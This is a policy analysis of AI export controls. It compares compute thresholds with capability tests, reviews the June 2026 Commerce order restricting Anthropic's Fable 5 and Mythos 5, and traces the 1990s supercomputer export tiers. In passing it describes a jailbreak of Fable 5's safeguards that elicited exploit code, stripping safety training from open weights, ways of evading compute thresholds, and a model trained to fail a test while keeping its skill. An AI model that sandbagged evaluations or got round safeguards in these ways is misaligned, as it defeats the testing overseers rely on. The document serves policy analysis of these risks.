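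The rule remained as legal text for 22 months, most of them under an administration that opposed it, but it was never applied because Commerce abandoned it before anyone had to comply. It therefore offers almost no evidence about whether a list entry for weights would work. It does show that a contested restriction issued late in a president's term, and resting on executive authority alone, can fail once a new president takes office, even if nobody formally repeals it. The State Department's revisions to the Munitions List, issued the same week in January 2025, survived largely intact. They were narrower and more technical, and they faced no opponents comparable to the country's largest technology companies.

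## Sorting models by training compute or by measured capability

Export control tiers for AI models need a parameter to sort them by, as range and payload are used to sort missiles. BIS chose training compute for its 2025 rule on model weights and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The main alternative is to test what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network.

### The case for training compute

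Supporters of compute thresholds assume that before releasing a model, a developer knows how many operations were used to train it, that someone can count those operations, and that models trained with more operations are more capable.

Developers know a model's training compute early, because they have to reserve thousands of chips for months. The European Union's AI Act uses this to require early notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, as Pistillo and Villalobos explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

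Governments mostly have to rely on developers' own figures for training compute, because a finished file of weights does not reveal how many operations went into it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed European, American and British policy and found no independent technical check on reported figures. Cloud companies' billing records already show roughly how much computing a customer uses. Software can also recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Counters built into chips might be harder to fool, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

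Counting training operations is simple once someone decides which to include. The AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Training compute is linked to capability through scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute grows. Under the formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use, ten times more compute cuts the error by about 29 percent, and 15 percent more cuts it by about 2 percent. Because the decline is smooth, any threshold, including 10^26 operations, will separate models that are almost equally capable, just as a limit on missile range separates missiles with almost the same range. A more serious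 problem is that export controls are aimed at particular abilities, such as hacking, and developers can improve those without a larger training run.

### Four ways around a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that produce a more capable model without crossing a threshold.

A developer can stop training just below the threshold and then fine-tune the model. If it uses 8 × 10^25 operations at first and another 7 × 10^25 on general-purpose data later, the total is 1.5 × 10^26, although neither run reaches 10^26. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because it usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute and people do it constantly. At the end of 2024, one website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent of the original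 compute, which is roughly when it measurably improves general ability. This rule would catch disguised retraining but miss fine-tuning that improves a narrower skill. In one of their examples, fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute made a model much better at mathematics, and someone could presumably do the same with hacking.

The second technique is to reuse an older, larger model, for example by training a new one on its outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. The estimate is generous, because several of their examples are smaller than their teachers but not necessarily as good. In their comparison of models with equal performance, the best reused models needed 60 percent less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Even that would bring a 2 × 10^26 model down to 8 × 10^25. A developer could also train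 a very large model, never release it, and sell only a smaller model trained from it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating the smaller model whenever its teacher is above the threshold.

Developers can also enlarge a finished model by adding untrained weights and continuing the training. This takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training a model of the same size from scratch, depending on the method. The proposed remedy is to lower the threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10^25 operations, or even 2 × 10^25. Officials would then need to know how a developer built a model as well as how much compute it used.

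Careful drafting can close most of these gaps for developers who report honestly. The 2025 rule on weights counted fine-tuning toward training compute and, in many cases, also counted the operations used for an unpublished teacher model.

The fourth technique, more computation at the time of use, is harder to deal with. A model can give better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and the user keeps the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. They doubt that companies with many customers would find this economical, but a military buyer may need only a few very good answers. An exporter also can't count these operations before the transfer, because the buyer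 performs them afterwards.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected this shift to weaken thresholds in general. He relied partly on press reports, disputed by other observers, that larger training runs had disappointed the leading companies. His point about thresholds doesn't depend on those reports, because reasoning at the time of use makes models more capable whether or not larger training runs still do.

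All the savings above are rough. They come mostly from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes, on models from 2024 or earlier.

### The threshold loses its meaning

Developers also learn to train models more efficiently. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 operations to catch a particular ability. Two years later, a developer could produce the same ability with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the slowest rate, or about 2.8 × 10^22 at the fastest. A hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second could complete the smaller run in just over three days.

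The range is wide partly because researchers measure progress in different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at both the fall in compute for a fixed ability and the rise in ability for a fixed amount of compute, and stricter comparisons leave fewer models to study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that efficiency simply improves with time. It extrapolates that 88 percent of the gains from 2017 to 2023 came from two changes, the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale. If so, developers training on small clusters gain less than the headline rates, and the threshold goes out of date more slowly for them than for large developers. But the evidence stops in 2023.

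Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower compute thresholds. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months and the current threshold now covers too many of them. *The Closing Window* argues for lowering thresholds as training becomes more efficient. The right direction depends on the government's goal. If it wants to keep a lead over its rivals, it should control only the strongest models, so its threshold should rise with the frontier, as the 2025 rule's did. To keep a specific ability, such as help with a nerve agent, from everyone it distrusts, it has to lower the threshold each year and will eventually be trying to control models that a small company can train.

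### What capability tests measure

The second kind of government could measure the ability itself. In a cyber evaluation, testers typically give a model a simulated network or a program with known flaws and record how far it gets without human help. The 32-step attack that British and American testers used in July 2026 is an example. Biology is harder to test, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a pathogen. Testers instead ask it about laboratory problems, or measure "uplift", the difference in how well novices do a harmless task with and without the model.

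A high score is good evidence of an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Suppose a model breaks into a system in 5 percent of its attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Extra computation at the time of use can also improve results. In one coding test that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, a 1,000-fold increase raised scores as much as a more than 100-fold increase in training compute. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, warns companies that connecting a model to a new tool can take it across a threshold that its original assessment never considered.

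A capability tier therefore has to specify the passing score, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools. The MTCR's definition of range similarly specifies the conditions.

A capability-based rule must also specify whether testers switch off the model's safeguards. The MTCR ignores operating restrictions when it classes a drone, and the same reasoning applies to open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama model with less than $200 of computing.

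The developer of a closed model still controls the safeguards and can repair them, so an official could reasonably test the product as customers will use it. The result then depends on whether customers can get around the safeguards, which is what the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about in June 2026. Testing the model with and without its safeguards would show how dangerous it is in normal use and how dangerous it would be if someone stole the weights.

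### Can a developer move its own model down a tier?

Moonshot went further than safeguards with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web.

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. That would take Kimi K3.1 Pro out of a tier that began at an 85 percent success rate, but not out of one that began at 80 percent. Its tier under a compute threshold would probably not change, because removing a small part of the training material barely reduces the number of operations. Capability tests have the advantage that a developer can lower a model's tier by making it less dangerous.

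The change was still small compared with the progress between versions. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one is far better at hacking even without the material. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

Moonshot then published the weights, so anyone can try to train the model on the missing material. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests it could fulfill, so people can undo it with little compute. Restoring missing knowledge probably takes more compute, but it takes far less than training a new model. A developer might also train a model to fail a particular test without removing the skill. Officials could class an open model by its score after a fixed amount of extra training on hacking data, much as the MTCR classes a drone by the payload it could carry rather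 than the advertised one. Toh and Jain suggest such a test for safeguards, and it could cover missing knowledge as well.

### How Washington chooses models for review

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, adopts a capability test and does not use training compute. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyberdefense agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", and biological and chemical abilities play no part in that decision.

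The label has only minor consequences under the order. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or approval.

In practice, government requests have mattered more. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request and did not release it widely until July 9, according to Hogue-Spears. A White House official said OpenAI had not needed permission.

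The administration finished the testing framework by early August but kept the benchmarks and threshold figures classified, according to Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework*. Neither developers nor the government has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model.

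The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train models on published ones. Hiding the threshold and the procedure is harder to justify. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it, and has to ask the officials who set it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

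The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, does not select models for government review. Trump signed the one-page document with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Each company promises internal controls on areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

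The companies choose their own auditors, and the Accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also gives no threshold for "frontier". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the closer government scrutiny in the June order. However, the signatories agreed to develop shared standards, which could help officials assign models to tiers if outside audits all used the same tests.

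### Proposals for capability tiers

Toh and Jain propose three access tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. An independent body would judge each model by its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The model would go in the highest tier that any of these criteria indicates. Training compute would set a minimum tier, while tests of dangerous abilities would mostly decide which models enter the top tier. Nobody could publish the weights of top-tier models. Autonomy is a useful addition because a model that can run for days and acquire its own resources is more dangerous than one that only answers questions.

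Other parts of the scheme are too broad. Any system offered for use in financial market operations would fall into the top tier, so a modest trading model would face the same limits as the strongest hacking model. The scheme also gives no test scores that a developer could use to classify a model.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) focuses on what should happen once officials find a problem with a model. A narrow way around the model's safeguards would require a repair and monitoring. If the model gave moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer would have to limit access and keep better records. Officials would impose temporary restrictions if a model had a high-risk ability and safeguards that users can bypass, and would issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. A new agency would make a first judgment within 72 hours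 and a written one within 30 days, and its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline. The responses become stricter as the problem gets more serious, but the boundaries between levels are vague. The scheme would fit well with published test thresholds.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, nonbinding guidance from September 2025, grades systems by their intelligence and the scale of their use, according to Hogue-Spears. Scale of use matters for accidents and effects on public opinion but is a poor guide to weapons risk, because a single user may be enough to cause harm.

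The EU AI Act uses both compute and capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it has such capabilities. Caputo expects the Commission to rely mostly on the compute threshold in practice, because it can't evaluate every model and needs some cutoff.

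An early draft of a California bill, SB 1047, differed in that it also covered any model trained with enough compute to match the benchmark performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024. This threshold would have fallen by itself as training became more efficient, whereas the threshold in the 2025 export rule could only rise. The legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill, which the governor vetoed.

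### Scoring the options

| Condition for a workable tier | Training compute | Capability tests | Compute and tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can measure it before the transfer | Yes, but officials rely on the developer's figures | Yes, but a weak test understates ability | Yes, and officials need to test fewer models |
| It tracks the danger | Loosely | Best, for the abilities tested | Nearly as well as tests alone |
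| Buyers and developers can't easily evade it | Poor, especially against extra computation at the time of use | Fair, if testers remove safeguards and allow extra training | Good only if officials can also test models below the compute threshold |
| The dangerous value changes slowly | No | Mostly, though defenses also improve | The compute figure needs frequent revision, the test score less |
| Few suppliers operate outside the scheme | Gets worse as training becomes cheaper | Gets worse as training becomes cheaper | Gets worse as training becomes cheaper |

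Whether a hybrid works depends on how it combines the two measures. If a model has to exceed the compute threshold before officials may test it, a developer can avoid the test with any of the techniques above. If either measure is enough to put a model in the tier, as in the AI Act and Toh and Jain's scheme, a developer has to evade both, but the tier also includes large, harmless models. A better rule would use compute only to determine which models officials test automatically. Officials could also test any other model for a stated reason, and whether an exporter needs a license would depend on the test result.

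Such a scheme would need more testers than the United States now has. According to Rasser, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, had roughly 30 staff in mid-2026 and had carried out more than 40 evaluations. That may be enough people to test the main models of half a dozen developers, but far too few to retest every model that someone fine-tunes or connects to a new tool. Officials would therefore have to rely on developers to report important changes.

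## Access to a running model: the June 2026 order

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted access to two AI models without adding them to a control list or publishing a test they had failed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but their safeguards differ. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, through a program called Project Glasswing.

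The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

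Anthropic could still lawfully serve Americans, but the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address suggests where a customer is but reveals little about citizenship. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

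On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

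A third letter, on June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Access returned on July 1.

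### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive took the concern to the White House.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the officials' side, as reported by Rozenshtein. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. The warning came from Amazon, which makes this account more credible because Amazon stood to lose money if the government restricted Anthropic's best product.

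Anthropic described something much smaller. It wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. This turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities and, in one case, code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all weaker than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

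Anthropic had a stake in this result, but it named the models, and the government published no evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 could do the same things. The evidence therefore favors Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers extracted, but it does not show how much more a skilled attacker could have extracted with the same technique.

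Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff thought well of the old safeguards, which its secretary had treated as inadequate.

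The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to chosen partners. Semafor reported a separate worry that one of those partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. That is a conventional export control concern, and the government could have addressed it by naming that customer in the order.

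Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score very low on the gain over existing tools, but it might score higher on ease because the prompt was simple. A government could publish the score at which it would act, but it would need its own testers to check the scores companies submit.

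### Three things a government could control

Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, the content it produces, and access to the running model. The law treats the three differently, but the June letter did not clearly separate them.

| | Weights | A single output | Access to the running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a foreign user receives | The model itself | One answer, such as attack code | The ability to put questions to the model |
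| Is it an export or release under the EAR? | Yes if the file goes abroad; probably if a foreign employee can inspect it | Possibly, if the answer contains controlled technology | Doubtful |
| Whom a control affects | Foreign staff, and partners who hold copies | The few users who ask for something dangerous | Every foreign user |
| How the developer can comply | Licenses and internal security | Filters on answers | Identity checks, or a shutdown |

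Weights fit the regulations best, but a control on them would not affect ordinary customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. It would mainly affect the company's foreign researchers, who, as Rozenshtein points out, may be the people it needs to fix the flaw. The 2025 rule on weights waived the license requirement for permanent staff of companies based in favored countries, but the June order left Anthropic's foreign staff without an exemption for two weeks.

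The deemed-export rule may not cover weights. It excludes object code (compiled programs), and people can't read weights any more than they can read object code. If a court treated the two alike, a foreign engineer in California could handle the weights without a license, although sending them to London would still be an export. The government would answer that weights are technology, which is how BIS listed them in 2025. The *Harvard Law Review* essay on the order also says that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

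The government has a more promising argument about the model's outputs. The statute defines technology to include information "necessary" for developing, producing or using a controlled item. An answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might therefore itself be controlled technology, and the developer clearly sends that answer to the user. Suppose someone in Lyon asks Fable 5 to translate a contract and then asks it for a working attack on a power company's software. Only the second answer could need a license, and it would not need one if it only repeated a published manual.

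This argument does not appear in the letter. The letter listed the two models but no outputs, and it did not specify which controlled items the models would help anyone develop or use, as Mayer Brown points out. Outputs would also be hard to license, because nobody can classify an answer before the model has written it. In practice a developer would comply by filtering answers, which Anthropic was already doing with its classifiers. The dispute in June was about how well the filter worked, and an export license is poorly suited to settling that.

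### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

The June order depended on treating access itself as an export, which contradicted BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud services. In the first, on rented computing capacity, BIS (2009) also told the provider that it did not have to ask customers their nationality. But BIS kept one restriction, requiring a license if a provider knew that its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries make missiles.

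Under a second opinion, from January 2011, a cloud company's foreign staff could maintain its servers without a deemed-export license for the customer files stored there, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. They could still need a license for access to other controlled technology.

The third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to the Anthropic case because the provider supplied the software as well as the computer. Foreign customers used programs on an American server without downloading them. BIS concluded that this was not an export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government and the program contained controlled encryption. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when. That remark could support a control on outputs, but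 it hardly supports the view that every use of a program exports the program.

The regulations' definition of a release supports the same conclusion, because a Fable 5 user sees no weights, design or source code. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

The government could still make two arguments for treating access as a transfer. One concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The government could argue that if enough questions can extract a model's abilities, access is a slow way of handing the model over. The essay replies that engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat showing someone object code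 as a deemed export.

That comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be more practical than reconstructing a large program. A better reply is that distillation requires a large volume of outputs. One person who asks Fable 5 to debug a web page extracts almost nothing, so the distillation argument could justify limits on bulk users but not a ban on every foreigner.

The other argument is that an account password for Fable 5 resembles a software license key. Since December 2024, the regulations have controlled these keys at the same level as the software they allow someone to use, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. But a license key usually unlocks a program that the customer has or is about to receive, while a Fable 5 password lets a customer send questions to a program that Anthropic keeps. And if using software on an American server is not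 an export of it, as BIS said in 2014, there is no software export for the password to be part of.

The exception for published material creates a further problem for the government. The regulations do not cover technology and software that the public can get without restrictions on passing them on, including through subscriptions open to anyone. Fable 5 was on general sale, so Anthropic could argue that if a subscription transfers the model, the company published it on June 9. That argument would probably fail because customers cannot pass on weights they never receive. But the same fact helps Anthropic on the main question, which is whether a subscription transfers the model. The exception could not cover Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

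Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the existing law did not go that far. No court has ruled on whether it does. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, expects the distinction between exporting a technology and giving access to it to keep eroding as more capabilities move to the cloud. This trend may be a reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law had already changed in June.

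### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies, and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), on military intelligence. Both apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so neither supports the order if access to a running model is none of these. Each also fits the order poorly for other reasons.

Section 4817 covers only technology that federal agencies have identified in a process with public comment. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, so the agencies had no time to ask for comments on them. The government could say that the process need only identify a broad class of technology. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process.

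The statute also requires Commerce, when setting the level of a control, to consider which countries already face restrictions, and who would use the technology and for what purpose, according to the text on FindLaw. The June order treated Canada and North Korea alike. Under another paragraph, Commerce need not require a license for the sale of a finished product that a company generally sells to its customers. This does not forbid such a requirement, but it suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of transfers of know-how.

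The military-intelligence provision needs no comment period, but BIS limited it to risks involving China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking ability gives some basis for finding such a risk, but the firm knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreigner, regardless of country or use.

A nationality rule works only if the provider can verify nationality, and a provider that can do so would not need to exclude Belgians to keep out Russians. A defender of the order could argue that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account as a Belgian, so only a worldwide requirement would keep him out. But he can also open one as an American, and the order left Anthropic free to serve Americans.

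Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, said the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. With 90 minutes and under threat of prosecution, Anthropic was in no position to test that interpretation.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that officials used export controls because they probably wanted the models offline for everyone and had no other quick way to take them down. To use emergency economic powers, the President must declare an emergency whose source is substantially foreign. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things. No agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. On his reading, the order distinguished Americans from foreigners because that was how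 the only available tool worked. That would mean the government used a power over exports to restrict a domestic product.

### The suit that no court decided

Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to Legion's platform. The claim of dependence was somewhat awkward because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, but Legion's main legal argument, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, did not depend on how long it had used the model.

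Legion had dropped its claims by July 7 because the government had withdrawn the order (Sawicki 2026). No judge ruled on whether access is an export, whether section 4817 allows a letter without public comment, or whether a model is informational material. Commerce can therefore use the same reading again, and the next company will have no ruling to rely on.

This could easily happen again. A developer under such an order needs the department's goodwill to get its product back, so it has little reason to sue. The law firm HSF Kramer makes this point to its clients and suggests that negotiation may work faster than litigation. A customer has more reason to sue, but its suit serves little purpose once access returns. A court may therefore never review an order that lasts a few weeks.

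### What the provider could and could not enforce

R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can match a missile's serial number and visit the warehouse where it is supposed to be, but they can't do the same for a cloud service. The argument is right about tracking what users do, but it understates the provider's control. Anthropic held every copy of Fable 5 that customers could reach through its service, and it ended worldwide use in under seven hours. No government could do that with chips already in foreign data centers or with published weights.

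Excluding only some users was much harder. Anthropic says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and the company had not collected their nationalities. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. Checking passports would allow a more targeted order in future, but users would lose some privacy and convenience, and it would not stop anyone who borrowed an American's account.

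The June 26 list was easier to enforce. Anthropic already knew its Glasswing partners, so it could restore access to named organizations and let each manage its own staff, including foreigners. An access tier defined by vetted customers is therefore workable for a specialist product like Mythos 5. For a consumer product, it would mean vetting millions of people or restricting sales to institutions officials already know. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked the government picking the customers.

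Commerce defined the restricted class by two product names, which gave other developers no boundary to measure their own models against. A slightly retrained successor would have been unrestricted until Lutnick sent another letter, and the order never covered GPT-5.5, which could reproduce the reported findings. The order met only one condition for a workable tier, the one about suppliers, and only in the narrow sense that nobody else could sell Fable 5.

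### Was the order reasonable?

The best case for the order is that by June 12 a credible company had told officials that the most capable hacking model on the market could get past its own safeguards. If they had waited for a full assessment and the warning had been right, attackers would have had the model in the meantime. Christakis notes that Europeans, who have long called for safety enforcement of this kind, would also have felt pressure to act on such a warning. The restriction was reversible, and Anthropic ended up with a better classifier. A Commerce spokesman defended the two weeks to the first relaxation as fast work.

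Critics object mostly to how the government acted. It gave no written evidence and no standard, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary process for such models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the move "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on chips for China. Cybersecurity teams in allied countries lost a tool they were using to find their own weaknesses. There was also reason to suspect a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labeled a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company.

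Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, with third-party testing and protection against political favoritism. Anthropic objected to the standard, not to the power itself. It said that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so a rule that one such weakness justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

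The urgency could better justify a pause of a few days than one of 18. Officials could have run the reported prompts on a few other models, as Anthropic did, before sending the letter or over the following weekend. That would have quickly shown whether Fable 5 added anything. If officials had other evidence, they could have shown it to the company in confidence. An order that lapsed after a week unless the department produced a written finding would have kept nearly all of the protection and done much less damage.

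The license requirement is gone, but some of its effects remain. Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff to work with government testers and a significant share of computing power for government research. No published rule obliges the company to keep these promises, but they have force because Commerce could send another letter at any time, to Anthropic or to a competitor that declines to make similar promises.

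## Tiers for computing power: chips, clusters and rented access

A government can control chips, clusters of chips, or the computation that a cluster performs for paying customers. Chips are the easiest to classify because their makers publish performance figures. Controls on computation address the danger most directly, because a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. Over thirty years, American controls have moved from single machines toward computation, mostly because buyers kept finding ways to get computing power without buying a controlled machine.

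### The supercomputer tiers of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States licensed exports of high-performance computers, which other countries could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *Export Controls*, one of several GAO reports with that title, the Clinton administration made two changes in January 1996. It raised the level below which most exports needed no license from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, and it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 countries, mostly in Western Europe, could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2 had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, India and Russia, had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

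The limits then rose quickly. The table gives the speed above which a computer for a Tier 3 country needed a license.

| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, after a delay |
| By December 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 1999 figures come from the Federal Register (1999), and the 2001 figure comes from *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The Tier 2 limit doubled to 20,000 in 1999 and was removed in January 2001, when the administration merged those countries into Tier 1.

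The 1996 change also moved work from officials to companies. Computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. Exporters now had to screen their own customers and report sales above 2,000 MTOPS, and their reports were incomplete.

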